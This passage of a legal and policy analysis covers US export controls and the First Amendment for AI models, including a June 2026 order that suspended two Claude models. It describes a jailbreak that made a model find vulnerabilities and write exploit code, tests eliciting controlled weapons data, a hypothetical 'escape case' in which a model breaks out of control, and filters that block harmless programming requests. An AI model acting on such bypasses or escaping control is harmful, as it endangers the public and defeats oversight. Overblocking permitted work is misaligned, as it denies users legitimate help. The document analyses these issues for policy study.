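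Dunmore can probably now upload the weights to Singapore without a licence, unless it has received a letter of its own. The computers that will run them require more paperwork. Under the November rule, exporting advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. US-based companies like Dunmore are exempt, but the exporter must report the shipment.

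### A control on rented chips

The main purpose of the November rule was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they are barred from buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips located in a third country. The new rule aligns remote access with "existing controls on the physical shipment" of the technology, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

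An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over linked sites. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived. Data centres that were already serving one have 90 days to get a licence.

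| | Control on weights, January 2025 | Control on remote access to chips, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | The weights of a closed model | Advanced chips and the computers that contain them |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations in training | 12 million units of processing performance |
| Act that needs a licence | Sending the weights abroad, or releasing them to some foreign persons | Supplying or using chips to serve certain foreign companies |
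| Main parties bound | Developers and others who hold weights | Chip exporters and data-centre operators |
| Notable exemption | Published weights | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops |

The two controls can produce opposite results for the same model. If a Chinese company obtained stolen weights of Dunmore 3 and rented 500 H100s in another country to run them, the chips' 8 million units would be below the threshold, so this control would not apply, however dangerous the model was. If the company rented 2,000 of the same chips to train a model that only forecasts rain, the data centre would need a licence. The rule can slow the development of powerful models in China, but it does not depend on what a particular model can do.

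### When an answer is controlled technology

A model's answer can be an export, whether or not the model's weights are controlled. Under the EAR, information is controlled technology if it is necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons, cover "technical data", meaning information needed to design, make or operate a defence article. Just Security argues that both definitions depend on what the information would allow someone to do, not on whether an engineer or a computer produced it. This reading is sound, because a usable design for a missile part would be as dangerous in a chatbot's answer as in a leaked document.

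The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models give out technical data controlled under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It worked with a specialist who had analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR, and asked models from four leading US developers about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute did not publish the categories. Its testers asked plainly and did not try to get around the models' refusals, so a determined user might have obtained more.

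The tests were meant to show that models could produce this information, not how often they would. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct, and an error in a technical design can make it useless. An expert judged whether the answers were controlled, without an official ruling. The tests covered only the ITAR, so they did not measure how readily the models produce technology controlled under the EAR.

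Information that qualifies as published is exempt from export controls, and a developer will often be right that its model only repeats what is already public. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that appear in none of its sources, and sending those instructions to one customer in a private reply does not publish them.

Just Security argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that runs the model and grants access, because it decides which safeguards to use and whom to let in. Since civil liability is strict, trickery by a customer would not automatically excuse the company. On this view, the hosted attack on Dunmore 3 might involve an illegal export. Dunmore could be liable if the answers that helped a foreign customer make a pathogen contained controlled technology, even though it never sent anyone the weights.

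Complying with such a duty is very difficult. A specialist can take hours to classify one piece of technical information, while a model answers in seconds. Whether Dunmore may give an answer also depends on who is asking. It might be free to give an answer to a Canadian in Canada, need a licence to give the same answer to a South African in California, and be barred from giving it to a Russian in Russia. Customers can lie about their location and nationality. If Dunmore refused every question near a controlled subject, the model would be much less useful for ordinary work in aviation, manufacturing and research.

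Just Security therefore recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects, without requiring filters to block every controlled answer, and that regulators consider whether foreign models already provide the same information. This seems more realistic than requiring perfect filtering, but the government would have to decide which failures to tolerate.

### Technology control plans for foreign staff

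Deemed exports are a particular problem inside a laboratory, where staff may use models with few safeguards. If a foreign engineer asks such a model a question and the answer contains controlled technology, the company may have made an export even though the exchange took place on its own premises.

Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors manage this risk with a technology control plan, which sets out written procedures for keeping controlled information from unauthorised people. Just Security recommends that AI laboratories do the same. Under such a plan, Dunmore would screen its staff, train them in the rules, restrict physical and digital access, log what people ask its internal models and audit these measures regularly. An engineer who needed controlled information could work under a licence, while others would use a version of the model that refused requests about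 controlled subjects.

Such a plan is easier to follow when the controlled information is in a folder of drawings, because the company can lock the folder. Dunmore does not know everything its model can produce, so it would have to rely partly on filters and on reviewing the logs afterwards. By the time it reviews the logs, the engineer will already have read the answer. The logs could still be useful for safety more generally, since they would record what Dunmore's staff do with an unreleased model.

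The same rules can hinder safety testing. To find out whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, testers have to ask for that help and judge the replies, which may contain controlled information. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, evaluators must either use only US citizens, which lowers the quality of the evaluation somewhat, or risk a violation with serious civil and criminal penalties.

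### The case for export control and its gaps

The best argument for treating models as export items is that export law applies before a transfer and does not require a physical object. It covers uploads, conversations and even a glance at a screen. Acting before a transfer matters because weights are so easy to copy. The government can also refuse a licence because of what a recipient might do, without waiting for a victim to sue. The Diffusion Rule's storage conditions show that export law can also impose serious technical requirements, if officials choose to write them. Cremean (2026) supports considering AI controls under the 2018 statute but argues that they must be narrow and take competing interests into account.

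For now, the category mainly requires Dunmore to screen recipients and destinations, watch for forbidden uses, keep controlled technology away from unlicensed foreign staff and keep its records for five years. Liability for unlicensed transfers also gives Dunmore a reason to guard its weights, but since the November rule, no entry for weights has required it to meet a security standard. Other countries may not fill this gap. *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that international export control standards are open to interpretation when it comes to AI models, and that many governments are unsure how to apply them.

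The rules mostly do not cover domestic misuse, because answering a question from an American in Ohio is not an export. The ban on supporting weapons work could still apply if Dunmore knew that a customer was making a pathogen, but in the hosted attack Dunmore did not know.

As with encryption, the exporter does not have to show that its product is safe, although BIS may attach conditions to a licence. The largest gap is in the escape case, where Dunmore has no recipient to screen and has chosen to send nothing abroad. If it restricted the successor model to US citizens, kept every copy in San Francisco and logged every prompt, it could meet its export duties without testing whether the model might break out.

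## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on June 12, 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

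Late that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick required a licence to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

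Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers. The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so every American customer lost access to Fable 5 as well. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

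### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree that researchers had found a jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, demonstrated the jailbreak. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and described the order as a reluctant last resort. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler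 said the assessments came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same problems on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it. Anthropic said it had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak had unlocked only requests within that margin.

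The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the government's. Anthropic named the models it had compared, while the government released no test results. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the safeguards in place before the order and the improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with an order based on the weakness of the original safeguards. The news site teiss also cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

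Still, Anthropic was judging its own product. Its comparison covered what the researchers had obtained with the bypass, and a skilled attacker might have obtained more. The government may also have had classified evidence.

### The authorities that Commerce cited

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The first is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), in the section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) titled *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk that they will support military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The regulation defines such support narrowly, as activities like producing, operating or repairing certain military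 items for an intelligence arm of the armed forces.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the order required a licence for every foreign person, whether a Canadian programmer or a Russian officer, and the firm knows of no precedent for doing so on these grounds. The government could reply that the regulation covers the listed countries' intelligence agencies wherever they are, and that anyone can lend or sell a login. That argument would be reasonable if Commerce had evidence of logins being passed on this way, but the letter offered none.

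The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls on emerging technology, including by notifying a single company. According to teiss, an export control expert believed that Commerce had never used this power. FindLaw's copy of the provision limits the power to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up a process in which the president and several departments identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period.

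Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because "is informed" letters follow a different procedure from licence applications. This explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter, but not how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came to be identified as emerging technology. Without that identification, the second authority would be a weak basis for the order.

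### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If a customer in Toronto types a question and Anthropic's servers send back an answer, the provisions apply only if that exchange counts as one of the three. Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export.

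Much depends on what counts as a release of technology, a definition that the Bureau of Industry and Security revised in its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the agency explained at the time that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having potential access to technology is not one, because neither reveals how the thing works. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but learns little about the model weights that produced them.

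Under the 2016 rule, a hacker who breaks into a database and takes controlled technology is responsible for the release, and the unwitting owner is not. Dunmore would probably not be liable for an illegal export if foreign spies stole its weights, unless it had conspired with them or knew what they would do. The threat of export penalties therefore gives it less reason to guard against theft than one might expect.

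The agency's 2014 advice on cloud computing also favours Anthropic. A company had asked about an online store whose customers would run programs on the seller's servers without downloading them. According to extracts published by BSA, a software industry association, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2014) concluded that no software was exported, because the foreign user sends in data and receives processed data back, much as a Claude user sends a prompt and receives a reply. But BIS added that technology might still be exported in such a setting, so the opinion does not rule out controls on a particular answer.

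Commerce could argue that hosted access is equivalent to a release because competitors can imitate a model through distillation, as Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do. The Harvard essay responds by comparing hosted access to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from it. It would be odd to treat model access as a release because of laborious copying when the rule does not treat object code that way.

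This reply works well for foreign nationals inside the United States. It works less well for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. The better answer for them is that Anthropic sends no program at all. Distillation also takes a very large number of questions, so the risk of it would justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on all questions.

Rozenshtein raises another theory, that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Export law covers some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped a foreign customer build or operate one might need a licence. This theory avoids the problem that the customer never sees the model.

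But the theory does not fit Commerce's letter, in which Commerce required a licence for two entire models without specifying which answers were dangerous or which controlled items they related to. Most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the few that do, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

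A control on the weights alone would have been easier to justify, but it would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the bypass.

Anthropic might have had a defence in the exemption for published software. The Harvard essay calls this plausible, but the 2016 rule describes published software as software available without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic never offered the weights of Fable 5 that way. The defence becomes stronger if one accepts the government's premise that every customer who gets an answer also receives the model, because Anthropic would then have already given the model to an enormous number of people.

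### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering whether to extend export control to remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to cover a foreign person's access, through the internet or another network, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the tracker lists no later step.

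Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS needs new authority before it can control remote access. That inference is sensible but not decisive. In Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the sponsors of the Senate version say only that existing law does not "explicitly" address remote access, so the government could claim that the law already covers it implicitly. The November 2026 rule on rented chips does not settle the dispute either, because it regulates the supply and use of physical chips, which are plainly items under the EAR.

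### Why no court ruled on the order

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose, filed the only known lawsuit against the order. The company makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It called the harm to its business existential, because a company that falls behind in such a fast-moving field may not catch up.

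According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and violated the statutes on economic sanctions and administrative procedure. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* adds that Legion pointed to the lack of any export classification for access to hosted models. Legion planned to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order while the case continued.

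Commerce lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the suit once its access returned. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided that question, so BIS can make the same claim over hosted access again, and the next developer will have no ruling to rely on.

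### How access returned

Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. A second letter, of June 30, ended the requirement for both models.

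| Period in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | Approved US organisations |
| From July 1 | The general public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks about admitting more partners |

The June 30 letter removed the licence requirement entirely, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), although S&P Global calls the reversal partial. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited because Anthropic was still working out with the government who else should have it.

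Lutnick wrote that the restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and deal with security risks proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a copy seen by Reuters. Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to new models that significantly advance abilities that matter for national security, and to their safeguards. It also committed to notifying officials of serious jailbreaks, dedicating staff and computing power to joint research, and helping develop a voluntary industry standard.

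Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. If Anthropic was right that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous, the change made the model less useful to customers and added little safety.

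OpenAI also restricted access to its next model, GPT-5.6, which it previewed on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reports that officials had requested the limit and that OpenAI called it a short-term step towards wider release in the following weeks. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. The government had obtained a similar result without a public export order, though OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse so soon after Anthropic lost two products.

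### Speed and the missing standard

The best defence of the order is that the government had no other fast way to stop a dangerous release. The executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary review. The letter worked within hours, while making a new rule with public comment can take months. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks claimed, foreign attackers could have used it throughout that time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticizes the secrecy but concedes that Commerce may have no alternative to such private orders unless the government accepts broader safety regulation.

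In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

Commerce never published a standard that developers could use to predict such an order. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same abilities, what evidence Commerce had used, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). When the order ended, Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests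 (Fortune, 2026), but another developer could not use that explanation to test its own model.

The lack of a standard also made it hard to rule out a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a decision the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

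The order also cut off people who were trying to reduce the danger. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access while evaluating the two systems. Glasswing's defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had uncovered 23,019 software issues in such work, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Meanwhile, attackers could still use other companies' models.

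The damage to foreign trust is harder to assess. The order lasted only 18 days, and both sides wanted a quick settlement. But hospitals and ministries abroad now know that the US government can, in a single evening, cut off a model they depend on, which gives them a reason to keep a non-American alternative ready.

The need for speed could justify a short emergency order, but it does not explain why this one was so broad. Commerce could have exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on the first day instead of two weeks later, and it could have told the company what fix would end the restriction. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish technical thresholds in a temporary entry on its control list (code 0Y521). Every developer could then see which abilities concerned the government. When a congressman asked about making rules in advance, Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation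 "equates to more national security".

### A safety problem handled as a question of nationality

The order protected people against domestic misuse only because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, and so could not carry it out as written. If it could have checked, Anthropic could have obeyed the order in full and left Fable 5 online, with the bypass unrepaired, for every citizen and permanent resident of the United States. A British safety tester would have lost access that an American criminal kept.

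*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider controls for establishing users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep its domestic business through the next order, which would make that order less costly but also less protective.

Anthropic made the safety improvements through negotiation, not because the regulation required them. A company that applies for a licence under § 744.22 must describe any military-intelligence use or user it knows of, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial. The section includes no test of whether the model's safeguards work. Anthropic built the new classifier and offered the government earlier access because it wanted its products back online. Kessler told the House committee that other companies now know BIS has "tools at our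 disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process.

That threat is strongest against a company that can shut off access to its model. Both Claude models were hosted, so Anthropic could end access within hours of reading the letter. The same letter would have much less effect if Dunmore received it a day after publishing its model's weights.

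## Weights and outputs as protected speech

If officials ordered Dunmore not to publish the weights of Dunmore 3, its lawyers would probably turn first to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech against federal and state governments. They would argue that the weights, or the model's answers, are a kind of expression. Unlike export control, this category gives Dunmore no safety duty and limits the duties that governments may impose on it.

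First Amendment protection applies when the government restricts or compels expression, so a private website that refuses to host the weights does not violate it. If Dunmore wins its case, a court suspends or strikes down the rule, sometimes for every developer, not just the one that sued.

### Levels of scrutiny

How strictly judges review a rule depends on its effect on speech. If a rule has no real effect on expression, such as a limit on noise from a data centre's generators, the state needs only a rational reason for it and nearly always wins.

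Strict scrutiny applies mainly to rules that target speech because of its content. The government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work, and it usually fails. Intermediate scrutiny applies to rules that affect speech for reasons unrelated to its message. The Supreme Court set out the standard test in United States v. O'Brien (1968), the case of a protester who burned his draft card. The rule must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech more than that interest requires. The government doesn't have to choose the least restrictive rule available, but it needs evidence that the harm it wants to prevent is real.

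Requiring a licence to publish is the classic prior restraint. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, partly because an official can suppress a work by delaying a decision, and the public cannot judge something it has never seen. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a cinema operator was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and set out three safeguards. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, the court must rule promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. In a 1971 case about photographs seized by customs officers, the Court allowed 14 days to start proceedings and 60 days to finish them.

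These safeguards do not apply to every permit. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in a park, because the officials were not judging what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court. A licence for model weights could fall under either precedent, depending on whether a judge thinks the agency is reviewing the content of speech or the function of a machine.

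### The encryption code cases

Export licensing rules for encryption led to the first important rulings on whether software is speech. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers. The department allowed the book to be exported freely but then classed a floppy disk containing the same code as a munition. A federal judge in Washington upheld this decision in 1996. He assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government controlled the disk because of what a computer could do with it, so he applied only intermediate scrutiny. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over encryption export controls, the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the speech question.

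As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. He challenged the government's licensing rules for encryption software and won in the district court (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion without a firm deadline or review by a judge. The panel added that much software is not expressive. That September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the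 best-known ruling for code as speech is not a binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a licence for the electronic version. A trial judge sided with the government, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which also means little to most people. The court indicated that intermediate scrutiny was the right test but did not apply it because the export rules had just changed. It therefore left open whether the government could have won.

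In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who ran a hacker magazine whose website had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. They sued under a copyright statute that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting DeCSS, because the statute was aimed at what the program did when run, regardless of what its text might teach a programmer.

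Corley is the most useful of these cases for predicting a ruling on weights because it is a final appellate decision that applied a test and reached a result. It also distinguishes a program's function from the information it conveys, much as President Clinton's 1996 encryption order did.

### A hydrogen bomb article and TikTok

A program's function explains less when the danger comes from text that people read. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from unclassified material and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin ordered the magazine not to publish it. The judge accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but feared that it could help another country build the weapon sooner and thought that wrongly allowing publication might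 lead to nuclear war.

The order lasted about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order. United States v. Progressive is therefore weak precedent, though it shows that at least one judge was willing to block publication to prevent a catastrophe. A judge who followed the case would not excuse a model's dangerous answer merely because each fact in it was already public.

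In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a statute that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress was worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users, a concern unrelated to the content of their videos. The Court gave substantial weight to Congress's judgment about national security, but warned that its ruling was narrow and that new technology called for caution.

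That decision would help the government defend a frontier AI statute based on evidence of danger. It would help less in defending an action like the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because no legislature had studied the matter and the department did not explain its reasons in the letter.

### Training as expression

The slogan "AI is speech" combines four claims: that training a model is expression, that weights are speech, that outputs are speech, and that users have a right to receive those outputs. A court could accept one and reject the others.

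Corbin Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, defends the claim about training in *AI + 1A*. He argues that a developer exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets alignment objectives and shapes guardrails. He relies on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated some of social media companies' choices about their feeds as expressive. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) sees a similar problem with regulating the documents in which developers set out a model's values. Both arguments are persuasive against a law that tells Dunmore which political opinions to train into its model.

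They are less persuasive about a limit on computing power or a duty to keep weights on secure servers, because neither changes what the developer teaches the model. Dunmore could reply that the state may not restrict speech by targeting its raw materials, and cite the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. But those newspapers had readers, while nobody outside Dunmore has seen the successor model in the escape case, so it would be hard to say whom Dunmore was addressing by training it. Legislators therefore have the most freedom under the First Amendment to regulate internal use, which export control largely does not cover.

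### Weights as speech

Advocates of open models can cite court cases that treated code as speech. Some commenters told NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, that sharing weights deserves the protection some courts have given to open-source software. Lawfare has published a stronger argument that language models are themselves "pure speech" and that restrictions on them deserve strict scrutiny, though its author calls this contestable. Researchers exchange weights to learn from them, much as Bernstein wanted to exchange code, and a file can carry ideas even if few people can read it.

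Rozenshtein replies that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. It cites the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which depends on whether somebody intended to convey a particular message and whether an audience would probably understand it.

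That test is too loose to support their argument. In 1995 the Supreme Court observed that the First Amendment covers abstract paintings and nonsense verse, which have no message anyone could put into a sentence. Researchers may also get much better at reading weights, but that would not make weights a human message, since a biologist can read a genome that nobody wrote.

A court would probably treat Dunmore's decision to publish weights for other researchers as partly expressive, and then apply intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern is what the file can do. Commercial transfers to a single customer have a weaker claim to protection. A duty to secure the weights against theft raises no speech question, since it does not stop Dunmore from saying or publishing what it wants.

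### Outputs as speech

A model's answers look far more like speech than its weights do, because they consist of words and pictures that people understand. But it is hard to identify a speaker who has rights, and Salib (2024) argues that there is none. Developers design general models to generate almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user has thought of or believes. On this view, an answer no more expresses the developer's thoughts than a child's remarks express its parents' thoughts. Salib would still give some protection to listeners and to tools that help people speak, but less than the law gives to speech itself.

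Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, responds that developers decide which responses a model will provide, which resembles an editor's work. This reply is reasonable because newspapers print letters whose opinions the editor rejects, but an editor normally reads the letters first. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the constitutional answer might change if a platform left its judgments to an AI tool, and the majority did not settle that question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a boy's suicide, a Florida trial judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech, and the case later settled.

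The two camps agree about plain censorship. Salib and colleagues accept that courts would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, and Barthold accepts that the state can regulate product safety, though he points out that books and films are products too. They disagree about how strong a justification the state should need for a safety rule that also affects what a model tells people.

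How strictly courts review a safety rule depends largely on how the output causes harm. If Dunmore 3 runs commands that shut down a water plant, the words cause harm only because a machine executes them, and Corley supports regulating that function. If it gives a customer instructions for making a pathogen, the danger comes from a person understanding the answer. A rule against such answers depends on their content, so the comparison with computer code is less convincing. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court applied something stricter than intermediate scrutiny to a law that banned giving expert advice to terrorist groups, because the advice was communication, but it still upheld the law.

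Existing exceptions to free speech cover only part of this problem. In 1997 a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. Dunmore had no such intention in the hosted attack.

### A user's right to receive answers

A user can object to a restriction on a model's answers even if the model and its developer have no rights in them. Barthold relies on Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court did so to protect American readers, although the foreign governments that produced much of the material had no First Amendment rights. Barthold also relies on Stanley v. Georgia (1969), which protected a man's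 right to possess obscene films at home.

This is the most convincing of the four claims, because it does not require a judge to treat a program as a speaker or a developer as the author of every answer. It would be particularly useful against an order that removes a whole model. The Americans who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lost access to lawful answers on every subject, though the government's concern was hacking. A rule that made Dunmore block only detailed instructions for a pathogen would take much less from its users, and a court would probably uphold it if the filter did not also block much ordinary biology.

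The right belongs mainly to people in the United States. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a hospital in Nairobi could not bring the claim itself. Dunmore might still argue that it has its own right to speak to foreigners, but it would need to show that the answers are its speech.

### A licence to publish weights

As of October 2026, it was still unsettled whether model weights are protected speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls the question unclear and proposes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even so. That is prudent, since one adverse ruling could undo a system that assumes weights are unprotected.

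The table shows how a court that followed the cases above would likely treat three duties. Each prediction assumes that the duty applies generally to frontier developers and does not punish a particular company for its opinions.

| Duty | No burden on protected speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish weights | Valid | Probably valid if it depends on evidence of danger | Probably invalid, with a possible exception for proven catastrophic abilities |
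| Testing before release | Valid | Probably valid | Uncertain for narrow tests, invalid for tests of political opinion |
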